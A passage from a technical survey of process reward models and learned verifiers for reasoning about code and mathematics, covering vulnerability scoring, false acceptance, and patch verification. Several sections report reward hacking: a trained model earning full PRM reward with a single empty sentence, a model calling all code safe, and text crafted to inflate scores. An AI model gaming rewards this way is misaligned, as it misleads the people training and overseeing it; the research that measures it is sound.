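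The tasks Liu's team used resemble arguments about code in structure, though they don't involve code. In one set, the model must work out the price of a dish from a chain of statements comparing prices. In the other, it must decide whether a conclusion follows from given logical rules. In half the problems, the team altered the premises so that the conclusion no longer follows, which makes "Unknown" or "No" the correct response. A reviewer who sees the string search from Sistla and colleagues without the code that calls it is in the same position, because nothing in the function limits `start`.

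Before any extra training, three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters correctly answered almost none of the solvable price problems that took more than six steps. Training on worked examples also worked poorly, as did GRPO with outcome rewards. To address this, Liu and colleagues introduced ANCHOR, which places a correct derivation in every group of attempts. In a group with seven wrong attempts (reward 0) and one inserted derivation (reward 1), the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the correct derivation gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong attempt about −0.4. Without the inserted derivation, all the advantages would be zero.

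ANCHOR made training stable and substantially improved performance on both kinds of problem. It needs a complete correct derivation for each training problem, but not a learned judge of steps, which a model could exploit. Liu's team could generate the derivations automatically because the problems were synthetic. For a claim about all inputs to a program, the derivation would be a proof.

### Scoring code for vulnerabilities

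For real vulnerabilities, researchers usually take their known answers from bugs that have already been reported and fixed. They treat the version before the patch as vulnerable and the version after it as safe.

*SecCodePRM* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on such pairs. The PRM scores code, not reasoning about code. A step is roughly a block of lines between two blank lines. The PRM judges each block using only that block and everything before it, so it can also score unfinished programs.

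The team names human experts and static analysers such as CodeQL as sources of labels, but the procedure it describes in detail relies mainly on patches. In the vulnerable version, blocks that the patch changes are labelled "vulnerable" and the others "secure", while every block in the patched version is labelled "secure". Functions that call the vulnerable code can inherit its label. If no patch is available, every block takes the label of the whole function.

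These labels depend on how a programmer chose to fix the bug. If each statement in `store` were a step, a patch that lowers the cap from 16 to 15 would mark the `if` as vulnerable, while a patch that makes the array one slot longer would mark the declaration, even though the original function is the same. A "secure" label on patched code also means only that the known bug is gone, not that the code has been proven safe for all inputs.

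For each block, the PRM's score r is the probability of "secure" minus the probability of "vulnerable", so it lies between −1 and 1. The score for the whole program is a weighted average that gives the most weight to the riskiest blocks:

R = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

A smaller τ puts more weight on low scores. In an invented example, nine blocks score 0.9 and one scores −0.8. Their plain average is 0.73, which is high despite the bad block. With τ = 0.5, the bad block gets 77% of the weight and R is −0.41. But with 99 good blocks instead of nine, its weight falls to 23% and R rises to 0.51. A long file can therefore still score well with one dangerous block in it, which wouldn't happen if the program's score were the lowest block score.

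| Test | Measure | Best other method listed | SecCodePRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, whole functions | Accuracy | 60% | 72% |
| PrimeVul, whole functions in pairs | Accuracy | 72.5% | 96.8% |
| PreciseBugs, long examples | F1 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| SVEN, single blocks | F1 | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Yu and colleagues report that on PrimeVul, the PRM classified both the vulnerable and the patched version of a function correctly in 93.7% of pairs, and never called a patched function vulnerable. GPT-4 got both right in 12.9% of pairs. But the PRM scored 72% on SVEN, and a model that had learned to recognise vulnerabilities as well as the PrimeVul result suggests should do better. It may partly have learned features specific to PrimeVul, so independent replication would help.

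The results for single blocks are more modest but more relevant to step-level supervision. On SVEN, the PRM was 93.5% accurate, but only about 6% of the blocks were vulnerable, so labelling every block "secure" would have scored about 94%. The PRM found 56% of the vulnerable blocks, far more than the general language models in the comparison, which found at most 16%.

The block-level result for PreciseBugs can't be right as printed. The text gives an F1 of 100 and the table gives 90, while the reported accuracy is 93.9%. An F1 of 100 would require perfect accuracy. An F1 of 90 with this accuracy would require at least 27% of the blocks to be vulnerable, but according to the dataset statistics, only about 13% are, even within vulnerable examples.

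SecCodePRM also helps choose among newly written programs. It was tested on CWEval, which checks whether code both works and is secure, by ranking 20 candidates for each task. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, SecCodePRM's top-ranked candidate was a good program 42.9% of the time, compared with 32.7% when candidates were ranked by the generator's own probabilities. A general-purpose PRM with no security training achieved more than half of that improvement, reaching 38.7%.

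None of these experiments checks an argument. A developer who gets a low score for a block learns where to look but not why the block might be dangerous or which input would cause trouble.

### Scoring explanations of vulnerabilities

*VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does reward the explanation. Its model reads a C or C++ function along with related code, such as functions up to two calls away, and writes an analysis and a verdict. The related code is often essential. In one example from the Linux kernel, a function uses a pointer without checking it for null, and only the code of a helper function two calls down shows that the pointer can be null when memory runs out.

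Li's team first trained the model using GRPO with rewards for the verdict alone, and it performed worse than it had before. When the reward also required the right category of vulnerability, the model learned to call all code safe, because that was the easier way to earn the reward.

Their solution is a larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a judge. It sees the public description of the vulnerability, the patch and the message that came with the patch. It first decides whether the verdict is correct. If so, it also scores whether the analysis identifies the right code and whether it explains the cause correctly, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Leaving out a small penalty for bad formatting, the reward is

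R = 0.4 · r_verdict + [r_verdict > 0] · (0.2 · r_location + 0.4 · r_cause)

where r_verdict is 1 or −1. A wrong verdict earns −0.4, a right verdict with a useless explanation 0.4, and a right verdict with a full explanation 1. As in ReCode, a wrong result cancels any credit for the reasoning. The team also gives more weight to vulnerable code and to problems that the model usually gets wrong, so that "safe" is no longer the easy option.

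After this training, a 4-billion-parameter model correctly handled 22.6% of test pairs in a single attempt, identifying the known vulnerability in the old version and recognising that the patched version no longer had it. That is about three times the rate of Qwen3-4B, the model it started from, and competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1, which is roughly 150 times larger. The same judge model graded both the training and the test responses, so some of the improvement may reflect its grading biases. The team also compared its grades with those of other judges.

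The judge compares an explanation with the record of a known bug, but it doesn't label each step. The flawed chain about `store` reaches the right verdict but places the bug in the loop instead of the line after it. A judge given the patch would probably mark the location wrong. If it accepted the cause, "writes one slot past the end when `n` is 16", the chain would score 0.8 out of 1. That is better than the full marks an outcome reward would give, but the false step lowers the score by only 0.2. An arithmetic mistake in the middle of a longer chain might not lower the score at all if the location and cause were right.

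For patched code, the judge checks only whether the model correctly identifies the known vulnerability as fixed and explains how the patch prevents it. The model can therefore get full marks without showing that the function is safe in any other respect. A team reviewing new code has neither a vulnerability report nor a patch, so it can run the trained model but has no equivalent record to check the model's explanation against.

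## Why do process reward models accept plausible but wrong steps?

A process reward model (PRM) scoring a new argument has only the task and the text, unlike a judge that can compare an explanation with a patch and a vulnerability report. Which wrong steps pass therefore depends on the PRM's own errors. Scoring a wrong step or chain as right is called false acceptance. One cause is training data in which right steps outnumber wrong ones. Another is that well-written steps are usually right, so a PRM can learn to reward the writing. Using the PRM's scores for selection or training then makes both problems worse by favouring whatever the PRM overrates. Nearly all of the measurements below come from mathematics.

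### How often PRMs accept wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compares five models on PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark with about 80,000 labelled steps. ThinkPRM and GenPRM (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) both write an analysis of each step before judging it. GPT-4o is a general language model with no PRM training. The last column divides the first rate by the second, so a model that accepted steps at random would get 1.

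| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |

The Qwen PRM is a strong and popular open model, yet it accepts more than two thirds of the wrong steps. This failure is easy to miss because 89% of the steps it accepts are right. But the published counts imply that about 86% of all the steps are right, so accepting every step would give almost the same precision.

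PRMBench uses a broad definition of error that includes redundant steps and circular arguments. The Qwen PRM gets its lowest scores in those two categories, so the 69% probably overstates how often the model accepts a false statement.

### When right steps outnumber wrong ones

Agrawal's team counted the labels in PRM800K and found that 73.1% of the steps are right, but only 14.2% of the complete chains are. One wrong step makes the whole chain wrong, and several right steps usually come before it.

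This imbalance matters most for steps that a PRM can't judge. Suppose it sees no difference between the steps in some group, of which 73.1% are right, and gives them all the same score r. Its average cross-entropy loss is

−0.731 log r − 0.269 log(1 − r)

which is lowest at r = 0.731. Every step in the group, right or wrong, then gets 0.73 and clears a cut-off of 0.5. This is a sensible guess for steps from the same source, but anyone reading the score would take it for a pass.

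Raising the cut-off helps somewhat. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a PRM trained on PRM800K to output only scores. On PRMBench, it scored 8.2 points lower at a cut-off of 0.5 than at its best cut-off. But changing the cut-off doesn't change which of two steps scores higher, and best-of-N selection depends only on that order.

The imbalance between right and wrong steps is probably not the main cause. Agrawal's team removed it by training the Qwen PRM further on pairs of one right and one wrong step. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the false acceptance rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%, although the extra training may have been too short to undo what the PRM had already learned. According to She and colleagues, the Qwen PRM's labels came from rollouts that a judging model had filtered, not from PRM800K. GPT-4o, which had not learned from any such dataset, still accepted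 42% of wrong steps.

Process reward models also accept wrong steps because some of their training labels are wrong. A rollout label can mark a wrong step as right when the model corrects itself later. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also describes this problem. Zhao and colleagues found many such steps in their data, so they counted a step as right only if the success rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. This raised GenPRM's score on *ProcessBench* from 73.2 to 75.2.

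In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues warn about using a model to label steps written by a similar model. The labeling model may be prone to the same mistakes and label them as correct, in which case training reinforces them.

### Training on comparisons

Agrawal and colleagues' method, PRISM, trains a PRM to compare two possible next steps, one right and one wrong. It uses the same loss that ReCode used to compare whole lines of reasoning. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the share of right steps in the data doesn't affect it.

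PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs of correct and wrong next steps. The team made more by taking later steps from a solution and treating them as wrong continuations of an earlier point. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root is a wrong next step if the simplification hasn't happened yet. This increased the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training then moved from easy pairs to harder ones, but the team discarded pairs in which the PRM preferred the wrong step, which are the worst cases of false acceptance, because the PRM learns poorly from them.

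| Training of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Cross-entropy, with added pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Comparisons, without added pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM cut false acceptance by 22 points but roughly tripled the share of correct steps that the PRM rejects. On PRMBench, which scores each kind of error separately, the largest gain was on circular arguments, from 55.0 to 66.0, while the average over the four kinds of unsound step stayed at 71.0. This fits the added pairs, which teach a PRM to reject steps that come too early, whether or not they are true.

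PRISM brought little improvement on *ProcessBench*. On the benchmark's OlympiadBench problems, the PRM with PRISM located the first error in 58.5% of flawed solutions, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of flawless ones, down from 85.5%, and the combined score fell from 66.7 to 64.8. (The paper's column headings for these two rates appear to be swapped, judging by She and colleagues' results for the same PRM.) PRISM clearly made the PRM stricter, but there is less evidence that the PRM got better at recognising false statements.

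PRISM improved results when the PRM guided a search or chose among finished answers, including on LiveCodeBench, the only code benchmark in the study. The candidates there were programs, and tests decided which ones worked, so the result doesn't show whether PRISM can judge an argument about a program. When used as a reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PRISM led to a score of 42.5% on school arithmetic, compared with 31.2% for the original PRM. Results on two of the other five benchmarks were slightly worse.

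### What changes a PRM's score

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) edited thousands of solutions from *ProcessBench* and measured how the scores of two PRMs changed. The first four edits in the table preserve the solution's meaning, while the others damage the reasoning or separate it from the question it answers.

| Edit | Qwen PRM, average change | Skywork PRM, average change |
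|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a step | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Attach an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both PRMs rightly gave similar scores when only the wording changed. But they often still gave high scores when the solution answered a different question, and the Skywork PRM's scores barely changed when a solution introduced an unsupported assumption. It is unclear which PRM handles mismatched questions worse. The averages favour the Qwen PRM, but the paper's text says that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch and the Qwen PRM mostly misses it.

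Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That conclusion is too strong for the Qwen PRM, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers no longer matched. But the edits show that a solution disconnected from the problem can still score well if it reads like a solution.

She et al. give an example of an error that reads well. The problem asks for the smallest two-digit prime that neither stays the same nor becomes another prime when its digits are reversed. The answer is 19, because 91 is 7 × 13. The solution notes that 19 is prime but never reverses it, then moves on to 23 and stops there. Two PRMs that output only scores rated the step about 23 at 0.99 and 0.86. That step correctly says that 32 isn't prime, so a reader can spot the mistake only by remembering that the solution never checked 91.

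### Most accepted chains can be wrong

Suppose that 20 of every 100 chains are right and that a verifier accepts 80% of right chains and 27% of wrong ones. It accepts 16 right chains and 21.6 wrong ones, so 57% of the accepted chains are wrong. With p for the share of chains that are right, and a and b for the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong chains,

share of accepted chains that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

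If the verifier only accepts or rejects chains, sampling more of them makes it more likely that at least one passes, but in this example a passing chain is still correct only 43% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues prove that false acceptance imposes this kind of limit. They add that rejecting correct chains only slows the search, but their proof of this assumes a verifier that never accepts a wrong chain. The verifier in this example does accept wrong chains, and rejecting some correct ones lowers the share of passing chains that are correct from 48% to 43%.

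By the same calculation, PRISM lowers the share of accepted chains that are wrong from 74% to 68%, but far fewer chains pass, whether flawless or flawed. The calculation assumes that every chain has ten steps, that 20% of chains are flawless and the rest contain one wrong step, that a chain passes only if the PRM accepts every step, and that the PRM's errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the original Qwen PRM passes 62% of flawless chains and 45% of flawed ones, compared with 26% and 14% with PRISM.

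Real PRMs give graded scores, and picking the highest can make results worse as the number of samples grows. Suppose that 2% of wrong chains have some feature that earns them the highest scores of all, and that the PRM otherwise ranks every right chain above every wrong one. These chains make up 1.6% of the total, and the chance of picking a right chain from N samples is

0.984ᴺ − 0.784ᴺ

The PRM picks a correct solution 20% of the time with one sample, 76% with ten and 20% again with a hundred. With ten samples, usually none of the overrated chains appears. With a hundred, at least one appears 80% of the time, and the PRM picks it. A team that tested only ten candidates would see a large improvement and no sign of the later decline. Such a decline isn't inevitable, since Lightman's PRM still picked a correct solution 78% of the time from 1,860 candidates.

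### When training finds the errors

Reinforcement learning makes overrated steps more common, and a short calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, the probability of writing step y ends up proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/c)

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its PRM score and c is the strength of the penalty. Take a right step that scores 0.7 and a wrong one that scores 0.9, and suppose they are equally likely at first. With c = 0.1, the wrong step becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the right one, so the model picks it 88% of the time.

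Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with PRM scores as the only reward. With the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so a PRM that looks for errors gave it full marks. (The paper's summary combines these results as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.)

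To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, the team rephrased the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain.

It would be a mistake to read the other 57% as better reasoning. It survived a change of wording, but accuracy on the training problems had hardly moved, so much of it probably came from other features that the PRM overrates. The result also explains how a PRM can ignore rephrasing in one test and reward style in another. Ordinary solutions have little to lose from new wording, while the trained model had found wording that the PRM particularly favoured. (The team also searched directly for text that inflates the scores of flawed solutions, which worked well on the smallest PRM and much less well on the two larger ones.)

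The training test was harsh. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3% to 4% means the model solved about one. When a model almost never reasons correctly, training has very little good reasoning to reinforce, and exploiting the PRM may be the only way to raise the reward. An outcome reward would also have taught the model almost nothing. The test shows that ordinary training can find a PRM's weaknesses without anyone intending it, but not how often this would happen with a more capable model or easier problems. Still, a good PRM should have kept giving the flawed solutions low scores, and teams are most likely to want step rewards for problems their models rarely solve.

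### Rewarding the weakest step

When step scores serve as rewards, reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this summing is a main reason models learn to exploit PRMs.

In one nine-step example, the first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem, and the solution goes wrong at the fifth. The step scores, reconstructed from the published sums, are 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. They add up to 2.54, so the first step gets a large positive credit even though the final answer is wrong. A model trained this way learns to write more introductory steps and fewer that solve the problem. Adding high-scoring steps also raises the total, however little they contribute.

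Cheng's team replaced the sum with a minimum. The lowest score in the response becomes the credit for the lowest-scoring step and every step before it, and later steps get zero credit. In practice the team uses a smooth version that gives low scores more weight, much as SecCodePRM does for blocks of code. In the example, all nine steps then get negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the lowest, −0.32.

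With the sum, training collapsed almost immediately. With the minimum, PRM rewards gave results comparable to those from rewards based on known answers and took about 30% as many training steps. The best model also used known answers for a tenth of the problems and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. One of the three models in the study had only 1.5 billion parameters, though it was specialised in mathematics, so small size alone doesn't explain the failure Tiwari's team saw.

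Scoring a response by its lowest-scoring step doesn't remove every way to exploit a PRM. Tiwari's team also scored whole responses this way with the Qwen PRM, and that was the run where the model stopped attempting the problems. A response with one harmless sentence has no weak step to lower its score. Cheng and colleagues also saw responses shrink to one step or none, and had to change how training compares responses of different lengths. Checking against known answers helps because an empty response can't match one. The bug-finding study from the previous section tied the PRM's reward to a successful test for the same purpose.

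Their known-answer checks could fail too. Some long, repetitive responses passed the check, and training on them caused a sudden collapse within five updates.

Scoring a chain by its lowest step score also depends on how well the PRM judges the worst step. If a PRM independently accepts each wrong step 69% of the time, it misses all the errors in a chain with five of them only 16% of the time. But an argument that code is safe often fails at just one step, and the PRM misses a single error 69% of the time.

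### Writing an analysis before the verdict

A PRM that returns only a score has to judge the step in one pass. R-PRM (She et al.) is trained to write an analysis first. It reviews the earlier steps, identifies where the current step gets its data, checks that the step is consistent with what came before, and redoes the calculation. Then it answers yes or no to whether the step is correct. A larger model wrote the training examples, and She et al. kept only those whose verdict matched the human label in PRM800K. Further training favoured analyses that reached the right verdict.

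R-PRM scored 70.4 on *ProcessBench*, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on the same human-labelled dataset to output only scores. The table shows where the difference comes from. "Errors found" is the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first wrong step, and "flawless accepted" is the share of correct solutions that the PRM accepted.

| Problems | Bare scores: errors found | Bare scores: flawless accepted | R-PRM: errors found | R-PRM: flawless accepted |
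|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1% | 95.3% | 72.0% | 91.7% |
| MATH | 48.0% | 90.1% | 71.2% | 83.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 60.2% | 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8% | 86.1% | 55.5% | 65.6% |

On school arithmetic, R-PRM finds many more errors while rejecting few additional flawless solutions. On the hardest problems, it finds almost twice as many errors but also rejects about a third of the flawless solutions. In the example about reversed primes, R-PRM gave the faulty step a score of 0.05.

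GenPRM checks each step by writing an analysis and a short Python program, then running the program and reading its output. It scored 75.2 on *ProcessBench*, while a version trained on the same data without written analysis scored 60.0. Most of the gain came from the written analysis. With a vote over eight analyses, GenPRM scored 79.3 using the analysis alone, 79.9 when it also wrote a program but didn't run it, and 80.5 when it ran the program.

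A PRM can get such results without written analysis. The Qwen PRM gives only scores and still reached 73.5, ahead of R-PRM, though the two were trained on different data. PRM training isn't always necessary either. QwQ-32B, the general reasoning model that wrote GenPRM's training analyses, scored 83.7 by itself, slightly above the 82.6 of a 32-billion-parameter GenPRM with eight votes.

GenPRM's performance also varies a lot between benchmarks. In Agrawal's comparison on PRMBench, it had the lowest false acceptance rate of the five models but rejected almost half of the correct steps. A team that switches to this kind of PRM should check both rates on its own data.

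### From mathematics to program state

The acceptance calculation applies to code unchanged, because it depends only on three rates. However, a team would have to measure those rates on arguments about code, rather than reuse the 69% and 47% from PRMBench or the 43%, which describes one PRM and one small model.

Reasoning about code probably also has this imbalance between right and wrong steps. Arguments about code contain many easy true statements, such as the size of an array, and often only one or two steps where an error could make the whole argument wrong. A PRM trained on such arguments would be trained mostly on right steps and might give a high score to any range it couldn't calculate.

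Training pressure should also affect reasoning about code, and the empty bug explanations in the previous section are already an example. But what a model learns to write may differ from the openings and empty promises seen in mathematics. In arguments about memory safety, for example, it could learn to give ranges too wide to be wrong.

PRISM's added pairs look less suitable for code, where a proof may state an invariant before justifying it. PRISM would place the invariant before its justification and train the PRM to reject it, even if it is true. That may be a reasonable rule about order for mathematics, but for code it could penalise a normal way of writing a proof.

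Written analysis may help less with code than with mathematics. A PRM can often check an algebraic step by redoing a calculation already on the page. Checking a variable's range requires tracking the program's state, which the judges in the checkpoint study often got wrong even for a single input. If the analysis makes the same mistake as the step, the PRM will still approve the step. Zhao and colleagues list coding as a direction for future work, so GenPRM's results don't settle whether written analysis helps less with code.

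Running programs improved GenPRM only slightly, but execution could probably help more than that with claims about a single input. For a claim about all inputs, a script that finds no counterexample could even lead the PRM to accept a false step.

Checking where a step gets its data, as R-PRM does, seems useful for code. In the `str[i]` argument, the bound `i < len` comes from a comparison that runs after the read, and a PRM that looked for the source of the bound might catch the error. But the agent that made the mistake had also written out its reasoning, so asking a PRM for a written analysis doesn't guarantee that it will catch the error.

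Tiwari's edits would be easy to adapt. A team could take an argument that a PRM accepts and change a constant in the program without changing the argument. If the cap in `store` becomes 20, the step "`n` is at most 16" is false, and one run with `n` set to 20 proves it. A PRM that still accepts the step isn't checking it against the program. The test doesn't require proving that any code is safe, because it only uses claims that a single run can refute.

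## How reliable are verifiers that read code without running it?

Process reward models for mathematics evaluate text, but researchers have also tested learned verifiers on large amounts of real code. An execution-free verifier reads a change to a program and predicts whether it is correct, without running the program or its tests. Developers want such verifiers because running an unfamiliar project's tests requires installing its dependencies first, and automated attempts to do that often fail. The verifiers usually evaluate a patch, a set of edits meant to fix a reported problem. Some are also given a reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted.

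Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source Python projects. Each problem has tests that a correct patch should make pass and older tests that it shouldn't break.

### A template for comparing two patches

Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, asked whether a model can tell by reading alone if two patches for the same problem would get the same test results. Their agent could search the project and run small scripts to check how Python behaves, but it couldn't run the project's code. One pair of patches comes from the web framework Django, which was printing two-digit years wrongly for dates before the year 1000. Each patch replaces the body of a function with a single line:

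```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]   # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)      # patch 2
```

Patch 1 crashes on the year 476, but with an ordinary prompt the agent concluded that it was equivalent to Patch 2. The agent assumed that Patch 1 calls Python's built-in `format`, which turns 476 into "0476", and that the last two characters give "76". Patch 2 also gets "76", by taking the remainder after dividing by 100. But the file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date, and Python uses a function defined in the file over a built-in one with the same name. Patch 1 therefore calls the file's `format`, which fails when it tries to get the day of the month from the number 476.

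The arithmetic in the wrong answer is correct. The mistake is an unstated assumption about which function the name refers to, so a PRM that only redid the calculation would accept the answer.

Ugare and Chandra's remedy, which they call semi-formal reasoning, is a template that the agent fills in before answering:

1. A definition: two patches are equivalent if every existing test gives the same result with both.
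2. Premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
3. For each test, a claim that it will pass or fail with patch 1, a similar claim for patch 2, and a trace through the code to support each claim.
4. A counterexample, meaning a test whose result differs, or a reason why there is none.
5. A conclusion that follows from the definition.

In the Django case, tracing the test through patch 1 led the agent to look up `format`. It found the definition in the file and answered correctly.

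### Fewer false alarms, but nearly as many missed differences

Ugare and Chandra tested the template on 170 pairs of patches written by different agents and chosen to be difficult. In the equivalent pairs, both patches pass all the tests, while in the others, the patches look alike but only one passes. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with counts reconstructed from the published percentages.

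| | Ordinary prompt | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly | 55 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| Overall accuracy | 78.2% | 88.8% |
| Average number of steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

With the template, the agent's accuracy rose by more than 10 points, and it took 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from false alarms, which fell from 22 to 7. Missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, which could be chance, and the agent still missed about one real difference in six. When one of the patches is the reference, an agent that misses a difference accepts a patch that doesn't work.

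The design of the template may explain this. To report a difference, the agent has to name a test and trace it through both patches, which is likely to expose a false alarm. If it reports equivalence instead, it has to explain why no test would tell the patches apart, but it can write that explanation after tracing only some of the tests.

Missed differences are especially costly when most of the patches are wrong. By the acceptance formula from the last section, if only 20 of every 100 patches are right and a verifier makes errors at the rates in the table, 42% of the patches it accepts are wrong. (Ordinary patches should be easier to judge than these pairs.)

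A second experiment used a more typical sample of 200 patches, half of them correct, from an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro. The verifier compared each patch with the reference patch and could also read the new tests.

| How the verifier worked | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, from the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the project, ordinary prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
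| Exploring the project, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

Measuring the textual similarity of the two patches gets 73% accuracy, with the cut-off chosen to suit the data. Opus gained little from being able to explore the project until it had the template specifying what to look for. The 93.0% accuracy corresponds to 14 errors. The paper doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections, so the verifier may have accepted anywhere from none to 14 of the 100 wrong patches.

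### Unsupported claims in the template

Ugare and Chandra write that the template keeps the agent from skipping cases or making unsupported claims. Their own analysis of Opus's remaining errors on the 200 patches contradicts this. They found three main types of failure:

- The agent assumed what a function did without fully tracing it, despite the instructions.
- It guessed what an outside library did from the names of its functions when it didn't have the source code.
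- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference wouldn't affect the tests.

All three involve claims without adequate support. The template is only part of the prompt, and no software checks what the agent writes in it. The template probably makes guesses less common, but the agent can still put one where a trace belongs.

It can also lead to a wrong answer that looks well supported. In a separate test of 15 questions about code, one question was whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. The agent traced five functions, found a case where the directory could be empty and answered that the check was needed. It had overlooked a constructor that already handles this case. A PRM scoring the steps one at a time might score all five traces as correct, because the error came from a function the agent never followed to the end.

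The benefit also varies between models and tasks. With the template, Opus 4.5 located all the faulty code within five guesses for 47.8% of 90 Java bugs, up from 43.3% without it, a difference of four bugs. Sonnet 4.5's share fell from 31.1% to 30.0% with the template.

*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the template under harder conditions. Agents predicted whether a patch would pass its tests without seeing a reference patch, on projects recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. The newer Opus 4.8 scored 68.8% with the template and 69.5% with an ordinary prompt on 128 patches from SWE-bench-Live. On 200 patches from DeepSWE, it scored 69.0% with the template and 65.5% without it. Based on the published scores, Opus 4.8 with the template rejected only 28 of the 64 bad patches from SWE-bench-Live, and GLM-5, a weaker model,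 rejected 11.

He and colleagues were promoting a rival method and ran each of these comparisons only once. They also chose problems that are hard to judge. Still, their results suggest that the 93% depends heavily on having a reference patch or on familiar projects. Their own method has software check that every cited line of code exists, but they point out that such a check can't show that the line supports the claim. (The next section looks at arguments that a program can check more fully.)

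### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Ugare and Chandra scored only the final yes or no, because judging the steps would require expert review. They acknowledge that an agent can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They designed the template to make this less common but didn't measure whether it does. The 88.8% is therefore the accuracy of the verdicts, and the share of sound arguments could be much lower. Similarly, models in the termination study often gave correct verdicts without a valid proof.

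This kind of error is particularly easy to miss when an agent compares two patches. If both patches pass a test but the agent claims that both fail, it is wrong about each patch but still correctly concludes that the results are the same, and its final answer may also be right.

Researchers could catch this error without experts by checking every claim like "This test will pass with patch 1" against the actual result, which running the tests already provides. This would show how often right answers contain wrong claims, as the print-statement checkpoints did for small programs. Only the traces would still need a human reader, and the template would make them easier to check because it puts each claim in its own field, which avoids much of the difficulty of splitting prose into steps.

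### Trained verifiers and checklists

Other execution-free verifiers score each patch, so that many attempts at the same problem can be ranked. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read the full record of an agent's work and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent solved the problem, using test results as the training labels. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The record can include output from commands the agent ran, so SWE-RM doesn't necessarily judge from the code alone.

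Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of problems that Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, and the share that the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. These gains required a lot of training data. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew, like the PRM in the last section's invented example.

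Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, used a checklist instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the project and writes about 20 criteria for a good patch, each with a weight wᵢ from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch and gives each criterion a mark sᵢ of 0 or 1. The patch's score is

S = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

With 16 attempts per problem by Qwen3-32B, the checklists picked a working patch for 40.6% of problems. Random choice would have picked one for 22.6% and a perfect selector for 51.4%, so the checklists captured a little over 60% of the possible gain. Running tests written by Sonnet reached 33.6%. SWE-RM also beat verifiers that run model-written tests. Reading code can therefore work better than running it when the only available tests were written by a model.

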